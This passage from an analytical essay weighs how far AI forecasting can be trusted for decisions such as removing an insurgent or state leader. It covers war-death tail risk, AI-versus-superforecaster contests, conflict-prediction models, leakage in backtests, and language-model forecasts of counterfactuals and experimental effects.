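People can also respond to a forecast. Monteiro illustrates this with Jervis's discussion of domino theory, the Cold War idea that a country that gives way on one issue will look weak and face challenges on others. Leaders who believe the theory take steps after each concession to show that they will stand firm elsewhere. If those steps work, the expected challenges don't come and the theory looks wrong, even though it might have been right if nobody had believed it.

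A forecast about leader removal could defeat itself in the same way. If a regime's officials read that it would collapse without its leader, they have a reason to name a successor. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Army officers who are thinking of deserting may stay loyal if they read that the regime will probably survive.

Keeping the forecast secret only partly solves this. If the official asked a publicly available language model, the target's advisers can ask it the same question. Rao notes that people now bet on ceasefires and military strikes on public prediction markets, where both sides can see the odds. Even a forecast that the target never sees can change what the official does. If it predicts revenge attacks and the official tightens security, the attacks may fail, and the forecast will then score badly even though it was useful.

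It is hard to know how often this matters. A monthly estimate of battle deaths that no commander reads probably changes very little, but a widely reported forecast that a named ruler's regime is about to fall could change a lot.

### A few wars cause most of the deaths

The bell-curve calculation suits changes in probability, which cannot exceed 100 percentage points, but deaths are limited only by the world's population. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

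Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 such wars from 1823 to 2003 and found that the sizes of the larger ones fit a power law:

Pr(*x*) ∝ *x*^(−1.53), for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths

Under this law, the chance that a war exceeds a given size *x* shrinks slowly as *x* grows, in proportion to *x*^(−0.53). About 30% of wars above the threshold should be more than ten times its size, and about 9% more than a hundred times. Clauset compares this with a country where heights average 1.7 metres, as in the United States, but follow a power law. About 180 million people there would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

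Clauset and Walter's team found that very large wars mainly get that way by escalating, and that few start out intense or last unusually long. Each further year of war carries about a 10% risk that the yearly death toll doubles and a 1% risk that it grows at least tenfold. They give the example of the First World War, which alliances spread across much of Europe after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Unlike large civil wars, large wars between states did not tend to become less intense over time, though the data include only 18 interstate wars that lasted more than a year. Killing a foreign head of state may therefore carry a greater risk of catastrophe than killing an insurgent commander.

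With outcomes like these, a policy can look good in almost every past case and still do harm on average. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 leader removals save 2,000 lives each, and that the other one starts a war that kills 5 million people. On average, a removal then causes about 3,000 more deaths than it prevents. But a study of 59 removals, the number of killings in Jones and Olken's data, would have a 94% chance of including no such war. In that case, it would find that every removal saved 2,000 lives.

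*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) found a similar problem in data on 565 conflicts over the past 2,000 years. A single extreme case can greatly change the average death toll, and Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average is roughly two to three times the observed one. Part of that difference comes from possible wars larger than any so far, so the estimate depends on the assumption that such wars would follow the same pattern as known ones.

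The small number of large wars in the decades after 1945 does not show that the risk of war has fallen. In Clauset's model, this risk never changes, and periods with so few large wars are still common. The model also gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War.

An AI system could have an excellent forecasting record and still be badly wrong about such risks. If it gives a 0.1% chance to a catastrophe whose true chance is 1%, the mistake adds only 0.009², or about 0.00008, to its expected Brier score. Yet an official relying on that forecast would underestimate the expected deaths by a factor of ten.

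Leaving a leader in place can also lead to a catastrophic war, so the official needs to know how much removal changes that risk. The evidence is far too imprecise to show this. In the example above, a change of a tenth of a percentage point was enough to turn a benefit into a loss, while Jones and Olken's interval for the effect of a killing on the chance that a large war starts runs from −16 to +11 points.

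### Why the averages still matter

Despite these problems, the record of expert judgement is a strong argument against ignoring the averages and trusting experts who know the country instead. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that on questions about events five years ahead, hardly anyone does much better than chance, and those who do are no better than simple extrapolation. He also described the view, dominant in psychology since Paul Meehl's 1954 book, that a statistical model of how an expert weighs the evidence nearly always does at least as well as the expert. Some researchers concluded that people who adjust a model's forecasts only make them worse.

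Detailed knowledge of a case can even be a handicap. Tetlock cited John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who recalled that analysts new to East Germany were the quickest to recognise that it was disintegrating, while the veterans were the slowest. Tetlock thinks this is because people who follow a situation from the start form a story too early and then have trouble giving it up.

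Judgements about cause and effect in a single case are especially prone to bias. In the early 1990s Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to answer yes and liberals no, and their answers matched their politics so closely that the question could have been used to measure ideology. An official who hears that "this case is different" should expect some of the same bias.

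The case for averages has limits too. Tetlock noted that some meteorologists and macroeconomists reject the pessimistic view, and that experts may improve on a model under some conditions. In his tournaments, superforecasters looking 400 days ahead were about as accurate as ordinary participants looking 80 days ahead, so people can learn to add some accuracy over shorter periods. Most of this evidence is also about predicting events. An average effect distorted by selection bias could mislead more than a good expert would.

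The official can combine the average effect with an expert's estimate for the particular case. In the invented example, someone who forecasts the average effect of +10 every time will typically be wrong by about 15 points. Suppose an expert's estimates for individual cases are unbiased but typically wrong by 20 points. A weighted combination of 64% average and 36% expert would typically be wrong by only 12 points, provided the two sets of errors are unrelated.

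If this expert predicts that removing the leader will lower the chance of peace by 20 points, the combined estimate is 0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × (−20), or about −1. The warning cancels the expected benefit but doesn't justify a forecast of −20. Setting these weights requires knowing how large the expert's past errors were, and few governments keep the necessary records.

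## How well AI forecasts political events

Contests now score AI forecasters on hundreds of questions, giving them a public record that most governments' experts lack. In 2026 the best AI systems roughly caught up with skilled human forecasters. However, most of the results so far come from questions about the next few weeks or months, and many have nothing to do with politics or war. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the official's insurgency than they first appear.

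### Contests between AI systems and people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Every two weeks the organisers release new questions about the future, so no system can have seen the answers in training. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, while a program generates dataset questions by filling in templates using regularly updated statistics. An example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date.

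In the first comparison, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model, which was about as accurate as the median answer from people with little or no forecasting experience. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later projected from the rate of progress that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026.

AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters sooner than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The margins of error overlap so much that the results are better evidence of parity than of an AI lead. Cassi's top-ranked system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects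 forecasts from several language models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a separate contest between professional forecasters and bots (automated forecasters, usually built around language models). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest round, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The table shows how quickly the gap has closed. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

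| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

Combining forecasts from many bots can be much worse than using a few good ones. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.1. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

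The winning systems are more specialised than the chatbot an official might type a question into. Metaculus also enters simple bots, which give one language model a summary of the news and a standard prompt. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of these bots reached the top ten, and only one reached the top twenty. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used, but the specialised systems can switch to newer models too.

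Bots and people also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing AI companies, now thinks the models are close.

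Cup rankings partly reflect how many questions each entrant answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's simple bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. It also came 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who ranked above it had answered that many too. Bots can answer every question with little effort, which gives them an advantage over people with limited time.

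### How many of the questions resemble the official's

About a tenth of the questions on ForecastBench come from ACLED's data on protests and political violence. ACLED supplied half of the original question bank, but datasets provide only half of each question set, and the organisers draw equally from each of the five datasets. Some market questions are also political. Others are closer to sports or weather forecasts, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

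Metaculus lists 17 subject categories for its spring 2026 contest, including politics, geopolitics and elections, but does not say how many questions were in each. The two questions it calls typical were about Tesla's car deliveries and whether OpenAI would file to go public. All the questions resolved between January and May, so every forecast was made less than five months ahead.

ForecastBench's dataset questions cover eight periods, from a week to ten years. The first forecasts date from July 2024, so none of the forecasts for three years or longer can be scored until at least mid-2027. The newest systems have much shorter records. Cassi's leading entry is dated 10 May 2026, so when the Institute announced parity on 16 July, only the entry's 7-day and 30-day forecasts on dataset questions could have come due. The official, who wants to know whether a war will end within a year, would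 be relying on a system with no track record for one-year forecasts.

### Whether AI adds anything to market prices

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, taken ten days before forecasts are due, so a system can do well by copying it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites the organisers' finding that the language model GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. The correlation between its forecasts and the prices was 0.994.

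*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well pure copying would score. The table uses ForecastBench's Brier Index, which Epoch AI describes as a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. The index is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
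|---|---|---|
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 | 0.055 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Someone who copies the price provided | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| ForecastBench's basic language models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |

Basic language models would have forecast better by copying the market price than by adjusting it, and without the price they were barely better than a coin toss. These models lack the search tools that the leading systems use, so the last row understates how well a good system could do without a price. The result is still a warning, because no public market exists for most of the questions a government asks in secret, such as what would follow the death of a particular commander.

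Cassi's system and the superforecasters did improve on the market price. Taken alone, Cassi's result would be very unlikely to arise by luck (*p* = 0.004), but Dominus tested 527 entries and none clearly beat the market after a correction for running so many tests. 442 did clearly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. That comparison is harsh because the price was ten days newer than the one available to the forecasters. Even against the older price, three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than simply copying it would have.

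Many market questions are also easy. Half had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders considered them almost settled. Whether an insurgency will survive its leader's death is unlikely to be so clear-cut.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so competes with the AI companies, raises another objection in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts on ForecastBench date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters mostly worked alone, although research has found that they do better in teams. The Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the different dates becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence of parity because people and bots answered the same questions at the same time.

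### Models built to forecast conflict

VIEWS and CAST forecast only conflict. VIEWS predicts battle deaths, and CAST predicts the number of violent events. According to The Economist, nearby oil or diamonds raise the risk that VIEWS predicts, because rebels who win can expect to profit from them.

CAST forecasts each type of event separately, including for individual provinces. It combines ACLED's records of political violence, which about 150 researchers compile, with other data such as infant mortality and whether peace talks have taken place. For July 2023, it correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará, where criminal factions had been fighting. One success among the many forecasts CAST makes is little evidence of its accuracy.

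Death-toll forecasts need a different scoring rule from yes-or-no forecasts. In the VIEWS contest, Hegre and colleagues mainly used the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the Brier score to every possible threshold (more than zero deaths, more than one, and so on) and adds up the results, so lower scores are again better. This rule can give different scores to the two forecasts that share an average of 1.2 deaths. If there is a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none, a forecaster who states exactly that will score about 1.2 on average, while one who forecasts a 60% chance of two deaths will score about 1.9.

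The models are weakest at predicting new wars. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, including VIEWS and CAST, and only where fighting has already started. He considers all models unreliable on new conflicts, partly because the data often don't include what sets a crisis off. For example, growing inequality may matter less than a change in how people perceive it.

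A model can have an excellent overall score despite this weakness. Suppose 13 of 100 provinces are violent this month, and next month one of them calms down and one peaceful province turns violent. The rule "next month will be like this month" is right about 98 provinces but misses the only new conflict. Katayoun Kishi, ACLED's chief data scientist, says the best predictor of conflict is past conflict, which is why the rule is so hard to beat.

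Even a good warning system would raise many false alarms. Suppose a better model flags 80% of the peaceful provinces that are about to turn violent, and 5% of those that aren't. On average it would flag 0.8 provinces correctly and 4.3 wrongly, so about one alarm in six would be right. Such a list might still help analysts decide where to look. *Promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* makes a similar recommendation, that governments use these models mainly to aid analysis and to spot conflicts that nobody expected.

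The official's questions fall on both sides of this divide. The models have a reasonable basis for forecasting how much violence an existing insurgency will cause over the next few months, but much less for forecasting whether killing its leader would start a war with the state that sponsors it.

### Why tests on past events flatter AI

A language model's correct answers about past political events may come from memory, because its training data covers those events. This makes past events a weak test of forecasting, even though their outcomes are already known. For example, a model asked what would happen after the death of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi in 2006 could answer correctly by recalling what al-Qaeda in Iraq did next.

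Such leaks can make a forecaster look much better than it is. Suppose a model's Brier score on hard political questions would be 0.20 without leaks. If the outcomes of 30% of the questions have leaked and the model answers those almost perfectly, its score improves to about 0.14.

Testing a model only on events that happened after its training data end, as Tiwari and colleagues did, reduces the risk that the data include the outcomes. But Karger and colleagues warn that developers' cutoff dates may be inaccurate and that later stages of training can add newer facts. Searches can also leak answers. An editor may have updated an article without changing its date, and a search engine may rank a page highly because of what happened later.

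*Pitfalls in evaluating language model forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) identifies this leakage through time as a persistent problem in tests of geopolitical forecasting. *Simulated ignorance fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a model to forecast as if the outcome were unknown doesn't solve it. Historical cases of leader removal are therefore nearly useless for measuring how well a language model would forecast the next one, though they may still be useful as evidence about leader removal itself.

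### Language models in the first days of the Iran war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tried to avoid leakage by testing five language models on a war that began after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, from the eve of the American and Israeli strikes to Iran's apology to its neighbours. For each moment, they gave the models earlier news from 12 outlets and asked three to five questions that later events could settle, for a total of 42. The news collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and they left it unfiltered so that it would be as repetitive and contradictory as the news an analyst reads.

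A forecaster's score was 1 minus the average distance between its answers and the outcomes. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.5.

| Subject | Questions | Average score of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and the economy | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries and new kinds of attack | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals and the new leadership | 7 | 0.67 |
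| All questions | 42 | 0.72 |

The models did best when one event led fairly mechanically to another, as when Qatar's halt in gas production pushed up prices. They did worse when the outcome depended on several governments judging one another's intentions. Their average score was lowest, at 0.55, on 3 March, when nine countries were already involved and the questions were about further expansion. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, scored below 0.5 on those questions, so they would have done better to answer 50% each time.

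The models' answers about the death of Iran's supreme leader were more cautious than what some officials hoped. They generally described a new leader who would need to look strong and a command structure that could keep fighting without central orders. By 6 March, some forecast a frozen conflict in the long run, which fairly describes the situation in December.

The scores are hard to interpret, partly because this scoring rule rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an average error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while one who says 100% has an average error of 0.30. Under the Brier score, the forecaster who says 70% would do better on average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that confident answers can inflate a model's score, and present the study more as an analysis of reasoning than as a contest.

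Some questions were also too vague to settle clearly. "Could these attacks lead to significant volatility in global oil prices?" has no threshold for "significant", and almost anyone would have answered yes. The researchers wrote the questions after the war had begun and judged them by 18 March, so the longest forecast covered less than three weeks. All 42 questions concern one war, so a single development could settle several of them. A difference of 0.12 between nine economic questions and seven political ones could easily come from the choice of questions.

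Even this design may not have kept out later news. One answer the paper places on 28 February discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which the paper dates to 3 March. The quotation may be in the wrong place. But the researchers downloaded the full text of articles from news sites, where editors often update a story under its original date.

The study suggests that language models can produce sensible analysis of a new war from the news alone. It didn't include human forecasters, so it can't show whether an experienced analyst with the same articles would have done better. Developers have also released stronger models since.

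### RAND's forecast for Iran

Integrated Strategic Forecasting, a system RAND completed in February, gave Iran's regime a 20% chance of collapse or replacement by the end of 2026. Anthony Vassalo, who leads RAND's work on prediction technology and formerly worked for the US Director of National Intelligence, calls it "the better crystal ball" that policymakers have long wanted.

The Economist presents RAND's system as part of a new wave of systems that use machine learning and language models. It does not explain which of these RAND's system uses, what data went into the Iran forecast or how accurate earlier forecasts were. An official would need all three to decide how much weight to give the 20%. For example, if the data included market prices, the system could produce a sensible number without adding any information to those prices.

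Improve the News' *Will the Islamic Republic of Iran Experience Regime Collapse by 2027?* reports a similar estimate from the prediction market Polymarket, which gave the regime a 19% chance of falling before 2027 on 4 May, ten days before The Economist published RAND's estimate. Anyone who had already seen the market price learned little from RAND's figure. The similarity doesn't show that RAND's system copied the market, since two independent forecasters could reach the same number.

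On 5 December the regime was still in power, with 26 days left in the year. If the 20% risk had been spread evenly from mid-May to the end of the year, only about 2.5% would remain for those days. An official who still quoted 20% on that date would overstate the risk about eightfold, even if the forecast had been exactly right in May.

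## How well AI forecasts the effects of actions

RAND forecast a 20% chance that Iran's regime would fall by the end of 2026, which anyone can score on 1 January 2027. But a forecast of how much Ali Khamenei's death changed that chance can never be scored, because no one can observe what would have happened if he had survived.

The official's insurgency raises the same problem, because only the forecast for the chosen option can be tested. If the government removes the leader, two AI systems that made the same forecast for removal get the same score, even if their forecasts for not removing the leader differed and so supported opposite decisions.

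Studying the case afterwards is of limited help. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*, drawing on earlier research, warns that conclusions about what would have happened often rest on speculative assumptions, which are most fragile when the imagined change is extreme. This warning applies to removing the ruler of a stable state, which is an extreme change.

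To score a forecast of an action's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened otherwise. In a computer game, they can find out by returning to a saved position, changing one thing and playing on. In a randomised experiment, the control group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment.

### Replaying history in a game

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, tried the first approach with people. Its FOCUS programme dealt with counterfactual forecasts, or claims about what would have happened if circumstances had been different. Intelligence agencies make these claims when they review a failure and conclude, for example, that double-checking an assumption would have prevented it. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* acknowledged that hardly anyone had measured how often such conclusions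 are right.

FOCUS used Civilization V, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Contestants studied a full record of a game between computer-controlled players, then predicted how it would have gone if something had been different at, for example, turn 100. The organisers knew the answer because they could run the altered game.

The rules kept contestants about as ignorant as real analysts. Contestants couldn't use machine learning, run their own altered games or read the game's code, so they didn't know how much of the outcome was due to chance.

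Philip Tetlock, who took part, gave his early impressions in a 2019 80,000 Hours interview, *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*. He said some people who knew the game very well made poor forecasts, while others who knew much less did reasonably well by applying simple statistical rules. According to IARPA's later summary, hundreds of people made predictions and FOCUS helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly. The summary doesn't give scores or report whether people who improved at the game also became better at judging real events. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock called the step from the game to real events a "leap of faith".

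Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, applied the idea to language models, using Freeciv, a game modelled on the Civilization series. A test of an effect forecast has five steps:

1. Computer-controlled players play to turn 60, and a program turns the position into a report of about 300 lines, with maps.
2. A language model reads the report and makes a baseline forecast, for example of whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.
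3. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing in the copy. So far they have either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury.
4. They tell the model about the change and ask for a new forecast.
5. The original and the altered copy both play on, so each has its own outcome. The researchers score the forecasts against what happened in the altered copy.

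Because the researchers impose the change themselves, the new forecast estimates P(Y | do(X)), the chance of outcome Y if someone intervenes to make change X. Contests about real events normally can't score this kind of forecast.

Nine models took both tests, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Lee and colleagues calculated each model's gain, which is how much closer its new forecast came to the altered game's outcome than its baseline forecast did. All nine had positive average gains on both tests, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the change of government and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. If these are differences in Brier scores, as the method suggests, they are modest compared with the same models' average Brier scores on ordinary questions about the game, which ranged from 0.220 to 0.313.

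A separate pilot with Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, seems to show the opposite. The model's Brier score rose from 0.169 at baseline to 0.360 with the change of government, which is much worse. Lee and colleagues also tested a placebo, an "if" clause that changed nothing, to check that the model was responding to the change itself and not merely to the word "if". The score with the placebo was 0.165.

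Both results can hold even for a single model, because they may rest on different comparisons. Suppose a model gives a civilisation a 20% chance of reaching 25 cities, and raises this to 30% when told that the civilisation will become a republic. The civilisation falls short in the original game but reaches 25 cities in the altered one. The baseline forecast scores 0.04 against the original game and 0.64 against the altered one, while the new forecast scores 0.49 against the altered game. The model has a gain of 0.15 because it moved its forecast in the right direction. But 0.49 is still a worse score than the 0.04 on the original game, because the new forecast gave only a 30% chance to what happened in the altered game.

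The other possibility is that Opus 4.5 misjudged what the change would do and would have done better to ignore it. We can't tell from the three scores alone which explanation is right. Either way, 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

The gains are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model can have a positive gain while getting the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose that becoming a republic raises the chance of reaching 25 cities from 40% to 50%. A model's baseline forecast is 70%, and it falls to 65% when the change is included in the prompt. The forecast moved in the wrong direction, but its expected Brier score improved by about 0.018 because 65% is closer to 50% than 70% is.

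A proper test would compare the predicted effect with the true one, which the researchers would have to measure by playing each version many times. If they played each version once, with independent random events, the two games would have the same outcome half the time, and another 20% of the time only the civilisation that didn't become a republic would reach 25 cities. After 1,000 games of each version, they would usually know the effect to within about 4 percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest such repeated runs as a future extension.

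They also plan to measure how often events occur together across many unaltered games. That would show whether models confuse an action's effect with the circumstances that usually accompany it, which is the mistake most likely to mislead the official.

The game leaves out much of what makes political interventions hard to predict. Its computer-controlled civilisations respond to a richer or stronger neighbour, but they follow fixed rules. They don't study how a rival leader was killed and reorganise their command, and they have no allies abroad who want revenge. Lee and colleagues warn that skill in this game may not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries. They suggest, among other things, using simulations in which language models play the people. Those opponents would be more flexible, but a forecaster could then succeed by predicting how another language model behaves,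 which may differ from how a general behaves.

Some evidence suggests that the game measures a more general skill. Across 30 models, those that did better on its ordinary yes-or-no questions also tended to do better on ForecastBench's real-world questions, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated). The correlation was strongest for forecasts 30 turns ahead, at 0.63. It fell to 0.17 at 150 turns, a correlation so weak that it could easily be due to chance.

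### Forecasting the results of experiments

Researchers can check forecasts of an action's effects against randomised experiments on real people. The largest recent test is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave language models the plans that economists had published before running their experiments, and asked the models to predict the effects. She then compared the forecasts with results first released in 2026, after each model's training data ended. For example, the models predicted how much certain pricing schemes would change the chance that a visitor to a shop buys something.

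The final sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Vivalt expressed every effect in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, so that effects on different outcomes, such as incomes and exam marks, can be compared. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, an error of 0.05 SD is half a point. The table compares the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with two simpler ways of forecasting.

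| Forecast | Median error (SD) | Mean error (SD) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, on 862 questions from 21 papers | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers, on the same questions | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Average of other studies of the same intervention, on older data | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

Someone who predicted no effect every time would have had a mean squared error of 0.040, and Astra cut that error by almost half. The last row shows how well an analyst could predict one study's result from the average of similar studies, without AI. It uses 635 evaluations of development programmes, such as cash transfers to poor families. The comparison is loose because the two sets of experiments differ, but it suggests that a model that reads a detailed plan can predict better than the average of similar studies.

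The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked for intervals that should contain the result 80% of the time. The intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of results for five of the six models, but only 65.3% for GPT-5.1, the oldest. Wider intervals generally came with larger errors, so their width helped identify which effects were hard to predict. This is useful to anyone who must act on a single case, where the effect may be far from the average.

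Leaked results probably don't explain this success. The models had no internet access, and Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and removed the affected papers. Without the papers that each model had forecast best, up to half of the sample, the models still beat the average of the remaining papers.

The sample favours the models in other ways. Vivalt's process generated 14,103 questions, but most had no clearly matching result in the published paper, and only about a tenth survived all the checks. Experiments with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast, and models tended to do better when the plan was longer. An AI system may forecast less well for an official who can't show it the relevant intelligence.

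AI forecasts did worse in other tests, partly because those tests used older models. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models simulate people's answers to predict 469 effects from 70 survey experiments in the United States. The predictions were informative but exaggerated the size of the effects. This may not matter to a campaign choosing the best of ten messages, because doubling every effect leaves the ranking unchanged. It matters a great deal to an official weighing one action against its costs. The exaggeration was milder in Vivalt's study. Where Astra predicted an effect 0.10 SD larger, the real effect was about 0.086 SD larger.

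In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested only the direction of effects. For each of 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals, they asked a GPT model to choose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. The model chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The model may have remembered some results, since the papers date from 2000 to 2024, but Chen and colleagues also looked separately at the 2024 papers, which it was less likely to have seen. If most published conclusions report some effect, the model could also have done well by rarely choosing "no relationship", since guessing between the other two options would be right closer to 50% of the time.

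Chen and colleagues asked each question several times, and the model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Repeating a question would therefore usually not have revealed a wrong answer. The model was least accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

A convincing account of how people would behave is not good evidence either. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) asked three small, older models to imitate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on attitudes to climate change. Each participant had seen one of 11 messages or none, and the models had to predict each person's beliefs, support for climate policies and willingness to act.

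The models imitated individuals almost as well as two standard regressions did. The models' typical error was 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their estimates of the messages' average effects were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4. The comparison favours the regressions somewhat, because they were fitted to real participants' answers.

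The two kinds of error can differ in size because an effect is a difference between groups. If a model overstates support for a policy by 20 points both among people who saw a message and among those who didn't, it still gets the message's effect exactly right. A model that is accurate for people who saw no message but 5 points too high for those who did gets the effect wrong by 5 points, even though it imitates both groups much more closely.

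When Li and Ji showed the models answers from similar respondents, all three models imitated people more closely, but their effect estimates got worse in eight of nine tests. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in its estimate of the effect on people's actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The simulated answers also tied actions to beliefs much more closely than real answers did. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in one model's simulated answers.

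Actions matter more to the official than attitudes. A language model might accurately describe how a group's commanders talk about their leader but misjudge whether they would keep fighting without the leader.

### Growth that suddenly breaks

All these tests concern typical effects, but much of the harm from removing a leader could come from a rare, extreme outcome such as a wider war. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models make worse forecasts of extremes for one kind of time series, which grows faster and faster and may then suddenly reverse, as an epidemic does when a government intervenes.

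They gave about 30 models the early part of each series, usually as bare numbers, and asked for five percentiles of the outcome, from the 10th (the value it had a 10% chance of falling below) to the 90th. They scored the whole distribution and compared the scores with an index of each model's general ability. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models forecast better, and a negative number that they forecast worse.

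| Series | Rank correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemic that grows exponentially, then declines | −0.62 |
| Simulated series that grows steadily, then drops | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices after 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles before the vaccine, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
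| Recent US influenza | +0.14 (could be chance) |

The contrast between the two simulated series suggests that a crash alone doesn't cause the problem. More capable models are better at detecting exponential growth, so they raise their upper estimates further, and those estimates are far too high when growth stops. The same skill makes them more accurate over short periods before growth stops. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they had ended in a reversal, which puts models that extrapolate the trend at a disadvantage. The measles data are better evidence because they include every usable season from 1928 to 1962, whether or not it was severe.

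Telling the models what the data described helped only sometimes. When the researchers named the country and the start date, more capable models became the better forecasters of COVID-19, but the results for hyperinflation did not change. The models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks, so they knew the history. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

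On the Freeciv questions, more capable models did worse when the researchers scored the whole distribution, but this problem did not show up on yes-or-no questions, where more capable models did better under the Brier score (a correlation of +0.45). The two scores also gave correlations with opposite signs when the researchers calculated both from the same forecasts.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Deaths in a war have been doubling every month, and two forecasters both give a 60% chance of more than 10,000 deaths in the coming year. The first gives a 10% chance of more than 50,000 deaths, and the second gives a 10% chance of more than 5 million. A ceasefire then holds the total to 2,000. On the question about 10,000 deaths, both forecasters have a Brier score of 0.36. The standard penalty for a 90th percentile forecast that turns out too high is a tenth of the overshoot,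 so the first forecaster's penalty is 4,800 and the second's is 499,800.

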